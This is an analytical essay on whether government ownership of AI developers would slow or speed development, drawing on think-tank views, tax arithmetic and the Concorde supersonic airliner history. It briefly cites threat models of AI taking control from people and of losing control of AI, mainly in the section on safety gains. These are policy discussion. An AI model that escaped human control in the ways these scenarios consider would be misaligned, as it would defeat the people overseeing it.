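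In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worry that the government would pick winners too early. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, and recall later headlines about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly and how Yahoo had won the search wars. If the government had invested in those companies, it would have had a reason to favour them over the newcomers that replaced them.

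In July, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) wrote in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that ownership would bring "another layer of political uncertainty". The June export controls had already led Anthropic to suspend access to two models. The two authors expect companies to put effort into pleasing officials instead of improving their products. They also share the concern that regulators would go easy on a company the government part-owned. On this view, innovation across the industry could slow down while the favoured company became less careful.

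The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, predicts that nationalisation would bring long reviews, licences and compliance rules. It also cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That intervention had nothing to do with product safety. Similar pressure on an AI developer might keep open a data centre that it no longer needed without leading to any more testing.

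American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026) predicts that government stakes would be "a drag on the pace of innovation", partly because the government could have directors on the boards of competing companies. Those directors would have a reason to manage the whole industry instead of helping one company beat another. People who worry about race dynamics might welcome the slowdown. A government that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little when one overtook the other, so it would have less reason to let either skip tests. It would still want both to stay ahead of Chinese developers, though.

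David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected for a different reason: he feared what a government could do with AI if it owned the developers. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes posts in which Sacks warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion". He predicted that a government could use AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He argued that the country would not really win the race if it beat China but ended up with a similar system of social control. He joked that he could "almost support" Senator Sanders's proposal as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blamed for frightening the public with predictions of huge job losses. His objections would apply equally to a state-owned developer that moved quickly.

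### People who count it as a safety gain

Schneier and Sanders want a public agency partly because it could decide not to train a model. They argue that companies now repeat each other's enormous training runs to impress investors, whereas a public agency could weigh the public costs and benefits of training and limit it accordingly. The agency would answer to Congress and would not pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

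Schneier and Sanders expect a public lab to restrain development, but they expect a minority government stake to help the companies. In an earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they argued that companies willing to give up shares expect to get back more in favourable government policy.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but explains how such a project could build in delays. The project could set one list of danger signs that would stop work, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve each major stage, including the start of training and the first internal use of a model.

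These delays would come when a model might be dangerous, whereas slow purchasing and hiring would delay safe and dangerous work alike, and could hold up safety tests. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) treats bureaucracy as a drawback for this reason, warning that it could lead to incompetence and even to AI taking control from people. The proposal's main safety benefit would come from a temporary monopoly, which would let the project pause for a few months at critical moments without being overtaken. To get far enough ahead to pause, the project would first speed development up by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

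Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects that merging Western developers would reduce racing between them and that bureaucracy would slow the combined project. But pooling their computing power could speed it up, and China might respond by centralising its own development. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at a dangerous moment might also be politically harder. The research note tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

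Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic about a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a US national project and under light regulation of private companies. They think a national project would make misuse less likely but raise the risk of war. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a US-led project with allied governments would be better because it would have a clearer lead over its adversaries and so less reason to rush.

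### Governments in a hurry

States can work quickly when their leaders think the result is urgent. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb less than three years after the US Army took charge of it in 1942. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, even though it stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The fire shows that a visible failure can make a public agency stop, though NASA did so only after the astronauts had died.

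The Pentagon's recent AI policy is a more direct reason not to assume that officials will be careful. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, set out a plan to speed up its use of AI. It wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. The department wants to deploy the newest models within 30 days of release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

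The memo also weakens some rules that would be expected to slow a public agency. It creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech reported by Air University, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks" and promised to remove them. The policy shows that officials may fear blame for delay more than for an accident when their leaders see falling behind as the worst failure. However, it mainly concerns how the armed forces use AI, so it does not show how the department would run a developer.

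Safeguards set by law would be harder for the project's leaders to remove. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give the safety board its powers, so that the leaders could not simply overrule it.

### A 5% stake and a government department

The mechanisms in this argument fit a government department much better than a company in which the state owns 5%. In the model of Hart and colleagues, the public manager is cautious because the government must approve each change. A small stake without votes gives the government no such power, so the company's managers could still cut costs and keep the savings, set researchers' pay freely, and buy chips without public bids.

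Protecting a company from political interference can remove the government's power, as a shareholder, to demand caution. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends that the government cap or suspend its votes and either avoid board seats or fill them with independent directors who have a narrow financial mandate. Safety rules would then come from ordinary law and independent regulators, and the government's stake would add no caution.

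Senator Sanders's bill would give the government half the shareholder votes, enough to block the election of directors who wanted to rush development. But shareholders do not normally vote on how long to test a model. To control those decisions, the government would need directors who could outvote the others, or a specific right to veto a release.

The best evidence would come from comparing similar developers under state and private control, or one developer before and after the state took control. Researchers would need to know how much time passed between the end of each model's training and its release, and how much of it was spent on safety tests rather than contracts and approvals. They would also need to know what happened when a model failed a test, and whether the developer's own researchers kept inventing safety methods. Studies of innovation in other state-owned firms can help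 with the last point, though few of those firms make products that could cause a disaster.

The most useful evidence about minority stakes would be a case in which a government used its shareholder rights to delay a profitable product on safety grounds. The delay would also have to be one that the government could not have ordered as a regulator, unlike the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

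## The argument that national rivalry matters more than ownership

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no announced stake in the company. It also buys AI for the armed forces, controls exports of AI chips and decides which safety rules to write, none of which requires owning shares. People who think national rivalry matters more than ownership conclude that a stake would change little. They expect officials who fear losing to China to push American AI companies forward whether or not the government shares in the profits.

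This view is right only if fear of a rival already strongly affects policy. An ownership stake must also add little to the interest the government already has in these companies, including the tax it collects from them.

### Racing without owning shares

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies use the language of national security to limit regulation, and calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump took office that year, he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its safeguards "onerous", and asked for a plan to maintain American dominance. The government bought into Intel months later, and OpenAI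 and Senator Sanders made their proposals more than a year later, so a government stake can't explain the decision.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Company leaders also appeal to national rivalry. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

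A government that wants a technology for strategic reasons can obtain it by contract. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign that the government can get strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. The United States has long contracted out nuclear weapons research. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power by an employee of a Honeywell subsidiary, notes that the subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency.

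### How much rivalry explains

These examples show that officials can favour speed even when the government owns no shares, but they don't show that rivalry is the reason. If *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is right that officials use security rhetoric strategically, some of them may want lighter rules for other reasons and cite China to justify them. A government stake could then give them another reason to do so.

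The race with China may also be exaggerated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of such a race as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as mainly between companies based in the United States. If that is right, commercial competition may explain much of the racing that the rivalry argument attributes to states.

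Officials can still act on a race that exists mostly in their own minds, as American officials did when they overestimated the Soviet missile force. China may also feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. The rivalry argument therefore needs only that officials believe in the race, but even this belief does not explain several recent American decisions:

- The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government concerned only with staying ahead would have had good reason to refuse. It also takes a percentage of the revenue when Nvidia sells AI chips in China, so it had a financial reason to agree.
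- The Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule it inherited from President Biden, and moved to rescind it, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). It kept and adapted other controls on advanced chips. The change of president altered the policy while the rival stayed the same.
- Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* reports. This denied the government the models of a leading American developer.

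None of these decisions required a government stake either. They suggest that money, party politics and the president's relations with particular companies can matter alongside rivalry. A stake could affect at least the money and the president's relations with companies.

*Architecture Without an Architect* also points out that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government can use contracts and light regulation to encourage them to hurry. But a company already racing its competitors may need little encouragement, in which case neither national rivalry nor a small government stake would change its speed much.

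### What the government already gets from tax

The federal government taxes corporate profits at a flat 21%, according to PwC's *Taxes on corporate income* (reviewed September 2026). It therefore already has a financial interest in any company that makes a taxable profit. The economist Dean Baker has proposed that companies give the government non-voting shares in place of the tax, in proportion to the tax rate. He says this would change only the form of the government's existing claim on profits.

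The current proposals would add shares to the tax. The government would receive 21% of taxable profit first, and its shares would then entitle it to part of the remaining 79%. If it owned a fraction s of the company, its total share of profit would be:

0.21 + s × 0.79

| Government stake | From tax | From shares | Total share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| 5% | 21% | 3.95% | about 25% |
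| 10% | 21% | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 39.5% | 60.5% |

If a safety rule reduces a company's taxable profit by $10 billion, the government loses $2.1 billion in tax even if it owns no shares. With a 5% stake, its total loss is about $2.5 billion, and with a 50% stake it is $6.05 billion. The government would need a stake of about 27% to lose as much through its shares as it does in tax.

The same calculation works for the value of a company. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation reflects the profits investors expect to keep after tax. If they expect to keep 79%, the government's claim on the other 21% is worth about $226 billion, more than five times as much as the proposed $42.6 billion stake. A delay that cut the valuation by a tenth would cost the government about $22.6 billion in future tax, on top of the $4.3 billion loss on its shares. Even without the shares, an official worried about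 public revenue would have a strong reason to avoid that delay.

The proposed stake is also small next to the federal budget. The government collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). At $42.6 billion, the stake would equal 0.8% of that, or about three days' receipts. The government could collect that full value only once, by selling the stake. If it kept the shares and received 5% of their value each year, it would get about $2.1 billion, or 0.04% of annual receipts.

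Senator Sanders's $7 trillion fund would be worth more than the government collects in a year, and its planned annual payments of $350 billion would equal 6.5% of receipts. The claim that a stake would add little to the government's interest therefore fits OpenAI's smaller offer much better than the Sanders bill.

Some opponents of that bill overstate the tax comparison. Unleash Prosperity's *Tech Companies Feel the Bern* (2026), a post from a free-market advocacy group, says that government already has nearly 50% ownership of successful companies. It adds up the 21% federal tax, a 5% state tax and a 23.8% tax on dividends and share sales. But shareholders pay the 23.8% tax only on what remains after the company's taxes. On $100 of profit, the company would pay $26 and its shareholders 23.8% of the remaining $74, for a total of about $44. Even that figure assumes that every shareholder pays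 the full rate. Taxation also doesn't give the government the voting power that Sanders wants.

A larger difficulty is that companies do not pay 21% tax on the profits they report to shareholders. EconoFact explains that taxable income is calculated under different rules, and that companies can reduce their tax with deductions, credits and losses from earlier years. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) had linked an earlier fall to a 2025 law that let companies deduct more of their investment spending. AI developers invest heavily, so they may pay little tax for years.

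If deductions reduced a developer's tax to 5% of its reported profit, a 5% stake would add another 4.75% and nearly double the government's share. If the developer made a loss, the government would collect no tax, but its stake could still gain value. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz give this as a reason to collect equity from AI companies, because the government would not have to wait for years of losses like Uber's or Amazon's to end before it had something of value.

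### What tax leaves out

A tax on every company gives the government little reason to prefer one American developer to another. Suppose $10 billion of profit moves from Anthropic to OpenAI. If both pay the full 21% tax rate, the government collects $2.1 billion either way. If it also owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it gains $395 million from the move. If OpenAI instead wins that profit from a Chinese company that pays no American tax, the government gains $2.1 billion without a stake and about $2.5 billion with one. A small stake therefore does more to give the government a favorite among American companies than to increase its interest in America beating China.

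The government has several ways to act on such a preference. American Action Forum, which opposes public stakes, warns that state-backed companies could gain an advantage in government contracts, and that customers might choose their AI tools to please the White House. Latitude Media argues that because the government regulates the grid, it could help a company it part-owned to connect a data centre quickly and pass the cost to other users. Two officials who ran the CHIPS programme under President Biden raised a similar conflict over Intel, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" (quoted in Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*).

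Equal stakes in all the leading developers, which OpenAI suggested, would remove most of this incentive. Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly argue that small holdings spread evenly across an industry carry less risk of corruption than large investments in particular companies. But the government would still have a reason to protect the companies in the scheme from newcomers outside it.

A safety rule can also lower a share price the day it is announced, long before it reduces tax revenue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see an advantage in giving the Treasury the same interest as other shareholders, because a company could no longer report large profits to investors and none to the tax authorities. But the Treasury would also share investors' dislike of an expensive safety rule.

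Governments sometimes regulate industries that bring them money. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post critical of the proposal, notes that Britain promoted electric cars despite its tax revenue from fossil fuels, and that governments tax cigarettes but still control them tightly. These examples suggest that public health or the environment can outweigh revenue, but they concern tax and do not show that a minister would be as willing to reduce the value of government-owned shares. The same post says that the Trump administration reversed course and backed Intel after taking its stake. Trump and Lutnick had been seeking business for Intel before then, so the stake may have strengthened their support without starting it.

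Votes and board seats could influence officials in a way that tax does not. A government director would meet the company's managers regularly and hear their objections to a safety rule, perhaps before the regulator had finished drafting it. The director would also see internal information that might reveal a danger, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this access to let a public owner act before harm occurs. These ties could therefore make the government either more protective of the company or better informed about its risks, depending partly on whether its directors answered to people who wanted the company to grow.

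According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the government's promise to vote with Intel's board also obliges it, with a few exceptions, to oppose any nominee or proposal that management does not support. Similar terms at an AI developer would leave the government with only personal ties as a means of influence, and officials can form those through defence contracts even if the government owns no shares.

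Ownership could also change whom voters blame if an AI company causes serious harm. Avi-Yonah thinks they may hold the government responsible if it part-owns the company, and that this could deter politicians from investing. A government that had already invested would have a reason to be more careful, or to hide problems. Either response would be an effect of ownership that could not be predicted from rivalry or the tax calculation.

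### What the rivalry argument predicts

If rivalry matters more than ownership, governments with and without stakes would treat their AI companies alike. A government that bought shares in a developer would not then relax its safety rules or give the developer more help than it gave similar companies it did not own. Its policy would change when it became more or less worried about a foreign rival, whoever owned the shares.

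The Trump administration's record alone cannot show whether ownership or national rivalry matters more. As Axios observed, the financial incentive that comes with a stake fits Trump's existing preference for light regulation. If the government took 5% of OpenAI and then rejected a new safety rule, either ownership or rivalry could explain the decision.

An export decision could be more revealing, because a government's interests as a shareholder and as a rival can conflict. Suppose a government owns part of a developer that could earn billions by selling an advanced model in China. It would gain from the sale as a shareholder but have a reason to forbid it as China's rival. If it forbade the sale as readily as it would for a developer it did not own, that would be good evidence that rivalry mattered more than ownership.

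## Do states stop losing projects? The supersonic airliner race

In the 1960s and 1970s, governments on both sides of the Cold War funded supersonic airliners. Britain and France developed Concorde together, the Soviet Union developed the Tupolev Tu-144, and the United States funded the Boeing 2707. Concorde entered service in 1976 and never earned back its cost. The Tu-144 carried passengers only from November 1977 until a crash in May 1978, according to Primal Nebula. The United States gave up in 1971, before Boeing had built a prototype.

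Critics of public stakes in AI companies predict that a government will hurry a project it has paid for, shield it from inconvenient rules and find it hard to abandon. The supersonic airliners are a test of this prediction because they all depended on public money but their builders had different owners. State-owned organisations built the Tu-144 and the French half of Concorde, while private companies built the British half and designed the American aircraft.

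### How the race began

In 1959 a committee of British aircraft companies and government researchers recommended an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at 1.8 times the speed of sound. In *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), Nick Gardner, who later prepared the government's cost estimates, recalled that the committee expected development to cost £75–95 million and airlines to buy between 150 and 500 aircraft. He also recalled that the committee had no economists, and that no later economic study gave the project any chance of recovering its development cost.

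The Treasury had doubts from the start. In June 1962 Henry Brooke, its minister for public spending, warned of the financial risks and did not think the airliner could cover its costs. In November, after leaving the Treasury, he was still concerned that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, would put in their own money. People expected a Concorde to cost £6 million when a Boeing 707 sold for £2 million, according to an account from San José State University. But ministers thought the aircraft might raise British and French prestige. Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet secretariat, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, ended the discussion by saying he would not let President de Gaulle do it alone.

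Concorde then prompted an American response. On 4 June 1963 the airline Pan American announced that it was reserving six Concordes. The next day President Kennedy committed the United States to building a better supersonic airliner than any other country's. Time reported that the competition had obviously prompted the timing, and HistoryNet recounts that Kennedy privately vowed to beat de Gaulle. His government wanted a 300-passenger aircraft that flew at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound, according to the encyclopedia entry *Supersonic Transport*.

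American officials disagreed about how fast to go. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned that the country would lose prestige without a supersonic airliner, because others would think it lacked the technology and the money. The State Department wanted a safe aircraft that could make a profit, and advised against compressing the schedule just to win a race, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the programme. In December 1963 two financial advisers to the president supported the programme but called it dangerous to tie its schedule to Concorde's. They expected a superior aircraft to win most of the market even if it arrived two or three years later. A year later, after possible contractors had failed to meet technical standards, President Johnson also called for time to develop the aircraft properly.

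The United States joined the race because of a rival but did not try to match the rival's pace. Its advisers could accept coming second because they thought airlines would wait for a better product. Officials who believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will win nearly everything would be less willing to come second.

Rivalry affected the work more in Europe. Owen writes that the perceived race helped set the pace of Concorde's development until 1971, and that some participants blamed hasty decisions on the wish to stay ahead of the Americans. The rivalry also made demand look stronger than it was. By 1967, 16 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes, partly because they feared competitors would fly supersonic aircraft first. The options, which British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) head George Edwards called "phoney orders", only reserved places in the delivery queue.

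Despite the haste, Concorde flew about 5,500 hours of tests before and around its entry into service, compared with less than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. Engineers at Farnborough also put a complete airframe through simulated flights, heating and cooling it to reproduce the stresses of supersonic travel. A new kind of aircraft needed more tests than an ordinary one, so the comparison does not prove that Concorde's makers were unusually careful. But it is evidence against the idea that a state-funded project in an international race will necessarily skimp on safety tests.

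### Britain's attempt to leave

Britain and France signed their agreement on 29 November 1962. It split the work, spending and sales revenue equally. As an international treaty, it also bound future governments, and it had no withdrawal clause. The project had grown quickly during the negotiations. In July the draft covered only feasibility studies, which the Treasury had capped at £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month producing one as well.

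British ministers left out the exit clause on purpose. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told an official that nobody could start such a large project with the French by assuming they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British side thought the French were the ones likely to back out.

Instead, Britain tried to leave. A Labour government took office in October 1964 and within ten days announced that it would cut "prestige projects" and wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently. It had not consulted France, or even its own aviation minister, Roy Jenkins. France wanted to continue. The British government's lawyers advised that if France sued at the International Court of Justice, Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

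Leaving would have cost more than staying, on the figures ministers had. Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament's proceedings, gives the official 1964 estimate of the total development cost as £275 million. Britain's half was about £138 million, some of which it had already spent. Leaving would have cost £200 million and given Britain no aircraft, while France could have finished Concorde and taken the credit. The 1964 estimate turned out to be far too low, but Denza recalled that the likely damages rose with the cost of the aircraft.

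British ministers could stop expensive projects when no treaty prevented it. In early 1965 they cancelled three military aircraft, including the TSR.2 bomber. BAC, a private company, was the main contractor for the TSR.2 and was also building Concorde, so the government cancelled one of the company's projects and kept the other. The comparison is imperfect, because the cancellations gave ministers a reason to keep Concorde. Jenkins thought that dropping all four aircraft within six months would have cut the industry too far. Cancelling the TSR.2 also made Concorde more expensive, since the two had shared the cost of developing an engine.

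The treaty may have been weaker than it looked. Senior sources later told Jenkins that France would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held out a little longer, though he could not verify this. He believed that the French had their own doubts and that a private approach could have ended the project. But Handel Davies, an engineer who dealt with his French counterparts at the time, was certain that French officials were ready to go to court.

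### The sunk-cost error

People make the sunk-cost error when they continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it. They can't recover that money either way, so only future costs and benefits should count, as *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* explains. Suppose a government has spent £900 million on an aircraft and needs another £100 million to finish it. The government should finish the aircraft if it would bring in £150 million, even though the whole project would lose £850 million, but should stop if it would bring in only £60 million.

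In a well-known experiment, researchers asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when another firm began selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar could not detect either. Many participants chose to spend the last 10% anyway, according to *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*. When the researchers did not mention the earlier spending, most participants refused to pay for the plane.

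Psychologists often use Concorde as an example of this error, as *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* does. The error does not describe the January 1965 decision well, because the threat of damages gave ministers a reason to continue that was unrelated to past spending. It describes the July 1974 decision better.

By then the legal obstacle had weakened. In 1968 Tony Benn, the British technology minister, had agreed with his French counterpart on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which would let both countries withdraw. Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and in early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that such a change had occurred, as the market had virtually disappeared. The two governments now had grounds to stop together, though British officials still thought France would probably sue if Britain left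 alone.

The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing chose to finish the 16 Concordes already in hand. Ken Binning, the official in charge of Concorde, recalled that they settled the matter in 15 minutes, largely as a question of honour. The prototypes had been flying for five years, and past spending may have made it harder to admit failure. Jobs mattered too. BAC built its share of Concorde mainly in Bristol, where Benn, again the minister responsible in 1974, had his constituency. But the two leaders did limit the loss by stopping at 16, as the manufacturers had proposed completing 60 aircraft by the end of 1981.

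Managers inside the project were also slow to accept bad news. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked on forecasting at BAC, studied earlier aircraft and predicted that Concorde would be much heavier, later and more expensive than planned. His managing director told him to tear up the paper, but came to accept the analysis over the following months. Champion's forecasts proved much more accurate than any others he knew of. BAC was a private company, so state ownership cannot explain the director's first reaction. But a company whose costs the government pays has little reason to welcome a forecast that might end the payments. Economists' theories of refinancing address this problem.

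### What the governments lost

Hansard gives the official estimates of Concorde's total development cost in cash and in 1962 prices, which remove the effect of inflation.

| Date of estimate | In cash | In 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
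| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

The cost estimate rose to between six and seven times its original level in cash terms, and to about three and a half times in real terms. Much of the increase came from weight. Gardner described how a heavier aircraft needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased air resistance, so Concorde needed more fuel and a stronger structure to carry it. The extra weight then required even larger wheels. The engineers had to redesign Concorde at least twice, and each aircraft cost about four times as much to build as they had expected.

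Sales covered less than half the cost of production. British Airways, BOAC's successor, bought five Concordes and Air France bought four, for an estimated £23 million each, according to *Concorde History*. No other airline wanted the remaining five, so the governments sold them to the same two airlines for £1 or one franc. In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off what it had paid, in return for 80% of any future surplus from flying Concorde. Concorde had earned no surplus by 1984, when the airline paid £16.5 million for the spare parts, took over the cost of supporting the aircraft and ended the arrangement.

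Britain lost an estimated £793 million, based on ministers' answers to Parliament. Its share of development came to £573 million, according to Hansard (1979). By the end of 1979 British manufacturers had also spent £366 million on production and received £146 million from sales and leases, a shortfall of £220 million (Hansard (1980)). Owen puts the total cost to British taxpayers at about £880 million. Both totals add pounds from different years, so they understate the loss in 1980 pounds. France, which split the costs equally with Britain, lost a similar amount.

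State ownership mattered most among Concorde's customers, the airlines. In 1962 Henry Hardman, a senior aviation official, warned his minister that the government's policy of building up the aircraft industry conflicted with its policy of expecting its airline to act commercially. The government responded by promising to cover BOAC's commitment until early flight tests had shown whether Concorde suited the airline. In 1974 British Airways still feared that flying the aircraft could substantially worsen its results. Every other airline eventually dropped out, leaving only the two owned by the governments paying for Concorde. A government that part-owned an AI developer could similarly tell its agencies to use that company's models, whether or not they were the best available.

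### Noise rules

Concorde exceeded the noise limits that the United States set in 1969 for new subsonic aircraft, although these did not apply to supersonic ones. According to *The Concorde* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of the US government's audit office, the aircraft sounded twice as loud as a Boeing 707 and four times as loud as a 747 to people under its take-off path. During its first year at Dulles airport near Washington, Concorde made less than 1% of the flights but attracted 79% of the noise complaints.

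The Environmental Protection Agency recommended refusing Concorde permission to land, and in January 1976 it proposed a rule that would effectively have banned the aircraft. The transportation secretary, William Coleman, instead allowed a 16-month trial. He listed goodwill between the United States, Britain and France as one of the trial's benefits.

In June 1978 his successor, Brock Adams, exempted 16 Concordes from the noise limits and required any later supersonic airliner to meet them. The exempted aircraft could not take off or land between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and their operators could not modify them in ways that made them louder. *Statement of U.S. Secretary of Transportation Brock Adams Concerning SST Noise Regulations* (Adams, 1978) gives reasons that include fairness to "two of our steadfast allies" and the similar treatment the first jets had received. Adams also said the trial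 had found no evidence of a threat to public health.

The United States owned no part of Concorde, so a financial stake cannot explain the exemption. But the governments that had paid for the aircraft lobbied hard for it abroad. The British campaign for access to New York involved the Foreign Office, the Department of Industry, the embassy in Washington and the consulate in New York. A partly state-owned AI company could expect similar help if a foreign regulator objected to one of its models.

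Concorde gained access to New York through the courts, so this was not a simple case of governments overriding a safety rule. The Port Authority, which ran Kennedy airport, banned Concorde in March 1976 while it studied the aircraft's low-frequency vibrations. It already had a noise limit for all aircraft, and the airlines' tests showed that Concorde could meet it, but the Authority neither applied that limit nor wrote a new one. In *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (Kaufman, 1977), a federal appeals court ruled that the airport had to admit Concorde until it set a reasonable rule for all aircraft. The Supreme Court declined to extend the ban that October. Time's *The SST bites the Big Apple* reports that a Boeing 707 registered slightly louder on its approach moments before the first Concorde landed.

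Britain seems to have been less interested in the noise at home. In August 1976 the Port Authority learned that the British did not plan to survey people living near Heathrow about Concorde, so it hired a British psychologist to survey them. Residents named Concorde as one of the three most annoying aircraft they heard, even though patriotism reduced the number who mentioned it. Staats does not explain why the British had no survey planned, and they could equally have lacked interest or wanted to avoid bad news.

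The United States also restricted its own project. In April 1970, while the government was still funding the Boeing 2707, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed banning civil aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over American land because of sonic booms. The rule would have kept the 2707 from flying at supersonic speed between New York and Los Angeles. It took effect in April 1973, two years after the 2707 project ended, so nobody can know whether the government would have adopted it if an American supersonic airliner had been ready to fly.

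The ban outlasted Concorde, which retired in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it, while private American companies were hoping to build new supersonic aircraft. A government can therefore relax a rule to help a domestic industry without owning its companies.

### Who stopped, and why

Adding the TSR.2 to the comparison helps to separate the effects of ownership from those of the treaty.

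| Project | Builder | Treaty with another country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, French half | Sud Aviation, state-owned | Yes | Completed |
| Concorde, British half | BAC, private until 1977 | Yes | Britain tried to leave in 1964, then completed it |
| TSR.2 bomber | BAC, private | No | Britain cancelled it in 1965 |
| Boeing 2707 | Boeing, private | No | The United States cancelled it in 1971 |
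| Tu-144 | Tupolev, state-owned | No | Soviet passenger flights ended after about six months |

Ownership of the builder explains little here. Britain and France continued Concorde together, although Britain's builder, BAC, was private and France's belonged to the state. BAC's two projects had different fates under the same owners. Britain nationalised BAC in April 1977, when Concorde was already in service. The Soviet Union owned its builder outright and still withdrew the Tu-144 from passenger service, though only after paying to develop it and put it into operation.

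Public funding was necessary in every case, but it did not determine which projects stopped. Boeing could have continued with its own money after 1971 and did not. The original British plan was for the companies to finance production, but by 1966 the government admitted that this would not happen. A private company would probably have abandoned Concorde then, so state money did keep a losing project going, although it did not save the 2707 or the TSR.2.

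The treaty best explains why Britain stayed in 1965. The best explanation for the United States leaving is that Congress decides spending separately from the president and can refuse what he asks for, as the Senate did in March 1971 when it voted against further funding for the 2707. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so such a defeat is much less likely. Parliamentary committees investigated Concorde repeatedly, with little apparent effect. In 1973 one criticised the decision to commit to the whole project at once, with no points at which Britain could have withdrawn. Another concluded in 1981 that Concorde had "acquired a life of its own and was out of control".

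These events also count against a simple version of the rivalry argument. Rivalry helped to start the project, but other commitments kept it going after the United States, the main Western rival, withdrew. If competition had been the main reason for continuing, the American withdrawal should have made it easier for Britain and France to stop. Instead they confirmed production of 16 aircraft in April 1972. The withdrawal even hurt Concorde's sales, because airlines no longer had to worry about competitors flying a faster American aircraft.

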